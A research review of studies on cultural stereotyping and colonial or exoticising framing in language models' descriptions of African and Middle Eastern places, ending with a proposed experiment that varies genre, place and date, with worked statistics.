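*Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models describe places for outsiders, as brochures do. It used a survey that asked people which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their own culture they considered most important. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into eleven facets, such as architecture, cuisine and religious rituals. The researchers checked 258 of its labels and found 97% correct.

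They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku describe the culture of the same nine countries. Each model wrote 425 descriptions of each country, five for each of 85 prompts. Another program recorded which facets each description mentioned. The researchers calculated each facet's share of all mentions separately for people and models, then compared the shares.

GPT-4o and Claude matched local priorities less well for countries more culturally distant from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. All three models also seemed to make the same mistakes, with error correlations of about 0.97. Van Liemt and colleagues suggest that the models share a "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for visitors' attention to whatever is unusual and easy to consume. They attribute this to similar web training data.

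The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers calculated every model's errors by subtracting the same survey results. Suppose people give architecture 60% of their mentions, food 20% and customs 20%. One model gives them 30%, 40% and 30%, and another gives 30%, 30% and 40%. The two models' shares have a correlation of −0.5. Their errors are −30, +20 and +10 points for the first model and −30, +10 and +20 for the second, and these have a correlation of 0.93.

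Architecture averaged 45% of the labels in the survey, while the models spread their mentions fairly evenly across the eleven facets. A long description will touch on most of the facets, whereas a survey answer may be only a few words. An even spread gives each facet about 9%. That is higher than the survey's figure for religious rituals (3.4%), which van Liemt and colleagues cite as a sign of exoticism, but it is also higher than the figure for sport (0.5%).

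The survey also covered Nigeria and Cameroon, but the comparison with models left them out. The errors were about as consistent for France and Germany as for India and Indonesia, so any tourist gaze in the models' output applies to Europe too.

### Praise that exoticises

Post-trained models usually describe countries politely. *Quite Good, but Not Enough* (2024), a study of 4,680 texts about nationalities, found ChatGPT's descriptions mostly positive and free of offensive language. *ChatGPT Exhibits Bias Toward Developed Countries Over Developing Ones* compared the ten highest-scoring countries on the Human Development Index with the ten lowest. ChatGPT was positive about all of them, but more so about the highest-scoring ten. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026), three models' neutral descriptions of African street scenes were very favourable, with average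 sentiment scores from 0.80 for Western Africa to 0.92 for Middle Africa.

Sentiment scores mostly reflect how pleasant the words are, so they can't detect praise that exoticises. For example, the invented description "a land of ancient rhythms, where smiling villagers still live as their ancestors did" is friendly throughout but matches the timelessness and exoticism parts of the coding scheme. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) similarly distinguishes exoticism from ordinary nationality bias in images.

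Comparing descriptions of different places helps to identify praise that relies on stereotypes. If a model calls both Dakar and Berlin "vibrant", the word is weak evidence of a stereotype about Dakar. "Resilient" is stronger evidence, because calling people resilient assumes they have faced hardship.

Post-training may encourage this sort of writing. The College of Charleston describes an experiment in which people read either real TripAdvisor descriptions of Indigenous cultural tours in Panama or ChatGPT's improved versions. They then answered questions about the text's tone, usefulness and credibility, and about whether they wanted to take the tour. ChatGPT's versions did better in several respects, but the questions did not cover how they portrayed Indigenous people. A developer who rewarded a model's answers for similar qualities could make exoticizing praise more common without noticing.

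Staff at Africa No Filter, an organisation that campaigns against stereotypes of the continent, questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's chatbot. Makura (2025) describes the results in *What AI chatbots really think about Africa*, a column for Semafor. The chatbots rejected the most extreme stereotypes but kept describing Africa as "resilient", "diverse" and "vibrant". When the staff asked the chatbots what news they remembered, the answers were mostly about war, coups and famine.

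The column gives no counts, does not quote complete answers, and does not appear to be based on a fuller study. Some of the questions were leading, such as "Is Africa a slum?" and "Is Africa civilized?" Asking about news also tends to elicit bad news about any continent, and the column does not compare the answers about Africa with answers about Europe or Asia.

Models can rate places less favourably when a question forces them to compare. According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), ChatGPT tended to choose richer regions when asked which places were "smarter" or "happier", and it often ranked large areas of Africa at the bottom. A model that writes a flattering travel description of a place may therefore still have unfavourable associations with it.

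### Explanations of the Middle East

Essays that explain a region's politics are a different kind of expository prose. In *Computational Orientalism*, Shahid (2026) turned Edward Said's criticisms of Western writing into the Middle East Cultural Sensitivity Score, which rates seven patterns from 0 (absent) to 3 (organising the whole answer) and averages the ratings.

Shahid wrote 140 opening prompts and followed each with three further questions. GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Abu Dhabi, each answered the full set, producing 280 conversations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the results. GPT-4 averaged 1.73 and Falcon 2.18.

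| Pattern | What raises the score | GPT-4 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | Treating the region as one culture | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| Agency gap | Presenting its people as passive | 1.52 | 2.48 |
| Epistemic center | Using Western theories as if they were neutral | 2.49 | 2.58 |
| Intelligibility asymmetry | Explaining its conflicts by culture and Western ones by institutions | 1.89 | 2.26 |
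| Temporal asymmetry | Placing it at an earlier stage of development | 1.62 | 2.23 |
| Exoticization | Making it enchanting or deficient | 1.04 | 1.63 |
| Legitimacy and authority | Dismissing local authority with labels such as "regime" | 1.77 | 1.64 |

Temporal asymmetry and exoticization correspond to parts of the coding scheme for colonial framing, and the agency gap is loosely related to the need for outside rule. GPT-4 scored lowest on exoticization. If genre matters, a travel piece about the same countries should score higher on exoticization, but Shahid's prompts included no travel writing.

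The scores also varied with the subject of the prompt:

| Prompt category | GPT-4 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and security | 2.04 | 2.24 |
| Change over time | 1.89 | 2.02 |
| Deterministic explanations | 1.85 | 2.52 |
| Essentialization and homogenization | 1.77 | 2.33 |
| Representation of others | 1.75 | 2.43 |
| Agency and passivity | 1.72 | 1.89 |
| Power and authority | 1.09 | 1.83 |

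GPT-4 averaged almost twice as high on questions about threats as on questions about power. Both categories called for explanatory prose about the same region, so a question's subject can change the framing considerably even when the genre stays the same. A study comparing travel pieces with essays would need to keep both the subject and the place constant.

Shahid also looked for "Said-washing", the paper's term for answers that warn against generalising and then generalise anyway. A typical answer mentions the region's enormous diversity and then discusses "Middle Eastern societies" as a single unit. The pattern appeared in 87.9% of GPT-4's conversations and 62.9% of Falcon's. Shahid suggests that post-training rewards the disclaimer without changing the analysis that follows, in which case the same framing survives in more polite wording.

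But many of the questions required generalisation. One asked how Middle Eastern and Western contexts differ in framing citizens' contributions to political debate. A careful historian would probably answer with a warning about diversity, followed by some general remarks. Without scores for human experts, or for the same questions about another region, it is hard to tell how much of the 87.9% is due to the model.

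The scoring is also uncertain. Shahid adjusted the instructions until an informal check showed that Claude's scores agreed with the researcher's own on 20 trial conversations, but did not measure agreement between independent human coders. On the question about political debate, GPT-4 received the maximum score for three patterns after describing participation in the Middle East as "restricted" and "state-controlled". Those words are accurate for several countries in the region, and the score does not clearly separate an accurate description from a condescending one.

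Shahid acknowledges that Falcon's higher average may reflect its small size. All the conversations were in English and took place between October 2024 and January 2025, so both models are now old. Nobody appears to have adapted the score to Africa.

Shahid traces the patterns from "colonial archive to training corpus to generated text" but did not search any training data. Some of the vocabulary is too recent to have come from the colonial archive. "Failed state", one of the labels the score penalises, became common in the 1990s. "Clash of civilizations", which Falcon's output partly defended, also became common that decade, after the American political scientist Samuel Huntington popularised it in 1993.

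### Colonial books or present-day stereotypes

Knowing what people now believe about Africa helps in judging where a model's picture of it comes from. The University of Bath's *Report reveals Western views of Africa are based on stereotypes of poverty* describes a survey of 1,126 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, run by psychologists with Africa No Filter. Participants wrote down three thoughts about either Africa or continental Europe, according to IT-Online.

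In Africa No Filter's *Stereotypes About Africa in Britain and the United States*, 57.9% of answers about Africa concerned animals and nature, compared with 16.8% of those about Europe. People also associated Africa with poverty, corruption and being uncivilised, and Europe with wealth and beautiful architecture. One participant called Africa "very hot and potentially dangerous for health".

Nature therefore dominates present-day thoughts about Africa. In the travel books that Kerby and colleagues analysed, landscape, animals, weather and the routine of travel together made up only 29.1% of the text. Three quick thoughts and a 400-page journal are too different to compare exactly, but a model could clearly learn to describe Africa as a wilderness from people alive today.

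News coverage has changed more. Danielová's *The Dark Continent then and now* compares a nineteenth-century British geographical journal with modern British media such as the BBC's *Focus on Africa* magazine. In the subtitle, Danielová describes the change as "from the land of savages to the land of wars".

The table compares the main words and ideas in the models' answers with those in writing from both periods. Nobody appears to have counted how often "vibrant" and "resilient" appear in both kinds of writing, so the entries for those words are judgements about usage.

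| In the models' answers | Colonial-era writing | Recent writing and opinion | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vibrant" | Unusual as praise for a society | Standard in tourism advertising | Recent |
| "Resilient" | Unusual for a whole people | Common in aid and development reports | Recent |
| Poverty | Present, often blamed on idleness | A leading association in the survey | Recent |
| Coups | Rarely a subject | Frequent news since independence | Recent |
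| War and famine | Both appear | Both appear, with charity appeals | Either |
| "Untamed beauty" | Explorers' awe at wild country | Safari brochures | Either |

Recent sources fit this vocabulary better. They also account for the details that can be dated, such as the war in Mogadishu and the hardship in South Sudan. The lodge article reads like an advertisement, and modern advertisements are plentiful.

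The source of the wilderness imagery is unclear, because explorers, brochures and the survey's participants all describe Africa in similar terms. Changes in vocabulary may also hide some of the influence of old books. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji found that the words associated with social groups kept changing while the attitudes behind them stayed much the same. A model could likewise have learned from Victorian travellers to associate Africa with nature and hardship, then learned in post-training to call it vibrant and resilient.

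## How to test whether the genre itself makes the difference

Testing whether the genre brings out a model's description of Africa requires an experiment that changes only the genre. The vocabulary of the model's answers can offer clues about where it learned that description, but not about whether the genre brought it out. Researchers have run similar experiments on other kinds of bias, and in most of them the form of the task affected the result.

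### Stories and multiple-choice questions

*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares stories with multiple-choice questions about the same situations, starting from an existing test called BBQ. One BBQ passage describes a man and a woman who both dropped out of graduate school. The question is which of them decided to pursue a different career, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

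For the story version, the researchers added that "one" of the two planned to marry and adopt children, while "the other" had an opportunity to work for an uncle. The model then continued the story, perhaps starting with a woman called Emily who had always dreamed of having a family. GPT-4 then answered the BBQ question based on the continuation, showing which role the model had given each person.

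A model may give the first role to whoever comes first, so each story had a second version with the man and woman in the opposite order. A pair of stories counted as neutral if the model assigned the roles by order both times or never identified anyone. The bias score is the share of stereotyped results minus the share that go against the stereotype. For example, shares of 30% and 12% give a score of 0.18.

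The ten models were neutral in 54% to 69% of the English cases, and their bias scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.18. In Korean, the scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.25. In English, a model's bias on the multiple-choice questions did not predict its bias in stories, and in Korean the relationship was slightly negative. Within a model family, the more capable models tended to be less biased on the questions but more biased in the stories.

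One possible reason is that post-training teaches models to recognise questions about stereotypes, but not stories where they could use one. However, the tasks differ in more than genre. The multiple-choice question offers "unknown" as an answer, whereas it is awkward to continue a story about two unnamed people without saying who they are.

In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) changed only the way a model had to answer. They gave three small open models 360 BBQ questions about gender as multiple-choice questions, statements to rate for agreement, and open-ended questions. The table gives the scores for questions that don't provide enough information to answer, on a scale from −100 to 100, where positive scores favour the stereotype.

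| Model | Multiple choice | Agreement scale | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | −0.1 | 9.2 |

Mistral was the most biased model on multiple choice and the least biased in free text, mainly because it guessed far less often in free text. The score multiplies how often a model guesses by how strongly its guesses favour the stereotype. Mistral guessed 36.5% of the time on multiple choice and 2.5% of the time in free text. Dividing the scores by these rates gives about 45 for multiple choice and 56 for free text, so its free-text guesses were at least as stereotyped as its multiple-choice ones.

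Gemma's score of −0.1 is also misleading, because about a quarter of its ratings agreed strongly with the stereotype but were cancelled out by ratings in the opposite direction. A genre experiment should therefore count refusals separately and count framings instead of averaging favourable and unfavourable descriptions.

Naming a genre or style can also change the content of a model's output. According to *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), the genre in a story prompt affects the types of character that models create. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) reports that the bias score of the image model Nano Banana 2 was 17.4 percentage points higher for storyboards than for photographs, and 27.5 points higher for comics than for photographs.

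In *Vernacular?* (2024), Aich, Liu and colleagues asked five models to answer questions in African American English about subjects such as the police and marijuana. The models often produced stereotyped language, even when the researchers supplied sample texts that contained none. These prompts are closer to genre prompts than those in the dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, because they name the variety of language wanted. But the researchers did not request answers to the same questions in other dialects, and some of their examples, such as "dey" and "aight", could be clumsy attempts at the dialect.

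### Direct questions about African stereotypes

Two recent datasets test models on stereotypes that people in Africa reported. Neither involves a literary genre, so their results indicate how models behave when a test addresses stereotypes directly.

For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,163 stereotypes from 107 volunteers, mostly Nigerians, with smaller groups from Kenya and Senegal. They paired each stereotype with its opposite, such as "Igbo people are business-oriented" and "Igbo people are not business-oriented", and checked which sentence a model gave a higher probability. The table shows how often the stereotype was more probable. A model with no preference would score 0.50.

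| Model | Share of pairs favouring the stereotype |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 |
| GPT-Neo, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | 0.69 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.63 |
| BioGPT Large (trained on biomedical text) | 0.55 |
| FinBERT (trained on financial text) | 0.50 |

These figures may overstate the bias. Many of the opposite sentences are longer or use rarer words, such as "uncaring", and a model usually gives such sentences a lower probability whatever they describe. Comparing the model's probabilities for "Belgians are warriors" and "Belgians are not warriors" would show how much of the preference for "Maasai are warriors" comes from the wording.

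*SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models for stereotypes. Local partners interviewed 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa by telephone, mostly in the participants' preferred languages, and collected 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 African languages. The researchers gave each model one sentence mentioning a trait and another mentioning a group, and checked whether it inferred one from the other without good reason. For example, a model should not conclude that a person is a politician because a sentence describes them as a liar.

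The table shows the percentage of stereotypes that each model endorsed, first in English and then in the local language.

| Model | Kenya (Swahili) | Ghana (Akan) | Nigeria (Hausa) | South Africa (Zulu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 23.6 / 19.8 | 9.2 / 9.6 | 8.8 / 17.0 | 5.7 / 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 / 16.8 | 4.5 / 7.8 | 8.1 / 9.3 | 2.5 / 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8 / 20.6 | 12.9 / 27.2 | 11.0 / 16.0 | 7.2 / 8.3 |
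| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 34.4 | 18.7 / 30.7 | 16.0 / 18.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.0 / 17.0 | 9.3 / 19.5 | 7.8 / 16.8 | 4.5 / 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5 / 26.9 | 14.1 / 29.5 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 12.1 / 17.8 |

The rate was higher in the local language in 17 of the 24 comparisons and higher in English in the other seven, five of which were for Kenya, although Verma and colleagues emphasise that it was higher in English "in many cases". They note that models often fail to write meaningfully in the local languages, so confusion could account for some of the difference.

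Most of these stereotypes have little to do with colonial framing. They describe how people see their neighbours, for example that the Kikuyu love money or that the police take bribes. The closest overlap is 128 stereotypes in SAFARI about witchcraft, ritual or black magic. Missionaries wrote about these subjects too, but the participants were reporting what people say now. Because the overlap is so small, a genre experiment needs its own plain requests, scored the same way as its travel pieces.

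### The closest existing experiment

Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, came closest to varying genre and place together. They asked six models to explain a topic to, for example, a Nigerian person, and to write a children's story about a topic for a Nigerian kid. They repeated this for 193 nationalities and collected over 3.6 million explanations and 370,000 stories.

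The distance between two answers is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer answer. Turning "Raj sat under a mango tree" into "Tommy sat under an apple tree" means replacing three of six words, so the distance is 0.5. By this measure, answers for different nationalities differed more than repeated answers for the same nationality, so the models were responding to the nationality. In all six models, stories varied more than explanations.

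This resembles what the claim about genre prompts predicts, but the experiment could not test that claim. The prompt gave the reader's nationality, and the model could set its story anywhere. Topic also varied with genre, since the stories were about honesty or farm animals and the explanations were about elections or inertia. Finally, the distance measure gives a new name for the hero at least as much weight as a change from "busy town" to "savage village".

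The words that distinguished GPT-3.5's stories for each nationality are more revealing. Those for Nigerian children included "Tunde" and "Lagos", but also "Zuri" and "Simba", which are Swahili words from the other side of the continent. Simba is also the hero of Disney's 1994 film *The Lion King*, which is a more likely source of the name than any colonial book. The stories for European children also had clichés, with "Merlin" and "Sherwood" typical of the British ones and "Lorelei" and the mountain spirit "Rübezahl" typical of the German ones. Bhatt and Diaz have published their data, so other researchers could apply the coding scheme for colonial framing to the stories without generating new text.

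### A design that separates genre, place and date

A fuller experiment would combine four genres (plain, philosophical, literary and travel) with two places (one African and one European) and three stated dates (none, 1890 and 2026). Each factor tests a different rival explanation.

| Step | Explanation it tests or rules out |
|---|---|
| Include plain requests | The model describes the African place this way in every genre |
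| Include a European place | The genre invites the same imagery everywhere |
| Use several neutral wordings | One leading or unusual phrase caused the result |
| Hide the place from the coders | Coders find the framing because they expect it in texts about Africa |
| State a date in some prompts, and estimate the date of the outputs | The undated prose is simply modern |
| Compare a model before and after post-training | Post-training introduced the framing |
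| Retrain without old text | Modern writing is enough to produce the framing |

The prompts should be identical except for the words that name the genre, place or date. For example, "Write 300 words about a morning in Cape Coast" could become "Write a 300-word travel piece about a morning in Cape Coast", and the same two prompts could be used for Porto as a European comparison. The subject should stay fixed because GPT-4's scores in Shahid's study varied almost twofold depending on the subject of the question. Towns are better than countries because country names can change. Ghana did not take that name until 1957, and a travel piece from 1890 would have called it the Gold Coast.

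The test needs more than one pair of towns. Bhagat and colleagues found that models write less distinctively about places that appear rarely in their training data, so the European towns should include some that few people write about. Otherwise, a difference between Cape Coast and Porto might reflect how much text exists about each.

The researchers should write roughly ten wordings of each genre prompt before they see any output. They should avoid questions such as "What ails Ghana?" and words such as "authentic" because these suggest an answer.

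Hiding the place from coders takes more than deleting its name. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026), a classifier identified a story's nationality almost perfectly from the original text, but did much worse after the researchers masked culturally associated words. Masking personal names, foods and landmarks would also make the place harder for human readers to guess. The adjectives and verbs should stay, because they convey much of the framing. Asking coders to guess the place after scoring each text would show whether the masking worked.

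Two coders should score every text, and the researchers should report how well they agree after allowing for chance. Cohen's kappa is a common measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each find a framing in 10% of the texts, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.67. The 94% figure makes the coding look more reliable than it is, because most texts don't contain the framing and the coders would often agree on those by chance.

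The full design has 24 combinations of genre, place and date, with 400 texts for each, or 9,600 texts per model. If two coders each spent two minutes on every text, they would need 640 hours in total. A first study could cover only undated plain requests and travel pieces, which would take about 107 hours. A language model could code further texts if it agreed well with the human coders, but Shahid warns that an automatic scorer may react to less fluent writing. Researchers would have to check the agreement separately for each model they test.

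Pieces written to a stated date can be compared with undated ones. Suppose stereotyped framings appear in 45% of travel pieces when the prompt gives the date as 1890, 8% when it gives 2026, and 20% when it gives no date. The undated rate is about a third of the way from the modern rate to the old one, since (20 − 8) / (45 − 8) ≈ 0.32. If the 2026 rate were 19% instead, the undated pieces would look like ordinary modern travel writing.

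This comparison is only suggestive because the model may exaggerate when asked to write as if in 1890. A classifier that dates text by its style would also show whether undated travel pieces about Cape Coast sound older than those about Porto.

To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers need an open model that is available both before and after post-training, such as OLMo. The earlier version only continues documents, so researchers should give both versions the opening of a document, such as a headline from a magazine's travel section. If the framing appears only in the post-trained version, old books are unlikely to be the direct cause.

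### A worked example

Suppose that the smaller study produces these invented results, with 400 texts in each combination:

| Place | Plain request | Travel piece | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 6% | 20% | 14 points |
| Portugal | 2% | 9% | 7 points |

Travel writing increases the framing by 14 points for Ghana and 7 points for Portugal. The increase for Portugal estimates the genre's effect on any country, so the extra effect for Ghana is the remaining 7 points.

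Chance could produce some of this difference. The variance of a percentage is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of texts. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, comes from adding the four variances and taking the square root:

√[(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 400] ≈ 0.028

The standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 1.5 to 12.5 points. The extra effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

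The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, but texts from the same prompt tend to be alike. With ten wordings and 40 texts from each, even a correlation of 0.02 between texts with the same wording multiplies the variance by 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78. The standard error rises to about 3.8 points, and the interval now includes zero. Using the same ten wordings for both countries would recover some of the lost precision, because the effect of a wording that encourages framing for both countries would partly cancel out.

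The result also depends on how researchers compare the increases. The rate rises 3.3-fold for Ghana and 4.5-fold for Portugal, so Portugal shows the larger effect in relative terms. Percentage points suit this claim better, because shifting weight from modern to old text adds points to the rate instead of multiplying it. Researchers should choose their main measure before they see the results and report both.

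Even a large and precise effect would not show that old text was responsible. A model trained only on recent text would produce the same figures if modern travel writers used the framing in 20% of their pieces about Ghana and 9% of those about Portugal, and modern reference works used it in 6% and 2%. The experiment would show that the genre matters more for Ghana, but not whether the model learned this difference from old or recent writing.

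### Retraining without old text

Comparing models trained with and without old text would settle this, but it is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of where models' cognitive biases come from, acknowledges that training models from scratch could have strengthened its conclusions but would have cost too much.

It takes less computing to train an existing model further on text from different periods. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues did this with 593 popular novels from the 1950s to the 2010s. They made a separate version of each of three models for every decade, then had each version complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". Llama 3 70B made the chief executive a woman in 8% of its answers after training on 1950s novels and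 in 22% after training on 2010s novels.

Each of these percentages comes from only 50 answers, so the changes between neighbouring decades are unreliable. Some trends are also hard to interpret. The share of answers with a Black mathematician fell from 28% to 6%, which the researchers link to under-representation in science, but the share with a white mathematician also fell, from 20% to 10%. Race may simply have come up less often in the newer versions' answers.

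The same method could compare travel books from the 1890s with those from the 2010s. It would show what a model can learn from each set, but not what an existing model learned from its training data.

Research on how bias develops suggests that the decisive change has to be made in pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested over 780 saved versions of open models with pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The smallest OLMo 2 model acquired most of its measured bias in the first 7% of pretraining, and post-training did little to change the overall level. The pairs cover stereotypes about groups such as women or Italians, so colonial framing in longer texts could develop differently.

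Their results also show that a retraining experiment could easily mislead. Ten models trained on the same data with different random starting points varied by 3.9 points in overall bias on one test and by 19.4 points on stereotypes about physical appearance. Removing Reddit from the training data raised the racial bias score on one test and lowered it on another. Researchers would therefore need several training runs with old text and several without.

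They would also need to control for the amount and kind of text removed. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a similar control with small, cheap models. The researchers added gender-swapped copies of sentences to the training data, then trained comparison models with the same number of random duplicates instead. The swapped copies clearly reduced bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly.

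For travel writing, researchers could remove old travel books from one group of models' training data and an equal amount of modern travel writing from another's. Both groups should receive the same replacement text from other genres. Without the second group, a drop in stereotyped framing might only mean that the models had seen less travel writing.

Suppose the extra effect for Ghana is 7 points in the original models and 2 points in models trained without old travel books. With 400 texts per combination, the standard error of this 5-point difference is about 4 points, so the comparison would be inconclusive. About 2,000 texts per combination would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points, before allowing for differences between training runs.

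If the effect fell that far only when the old books were missing, the books would be a cause of the framing in these models. If it stayed near 7 points, modern writing alone would be enough to produce it. That writing could still have passed colonial-era ideas to the models, but removing old books from the training data would probably not solve the problem.
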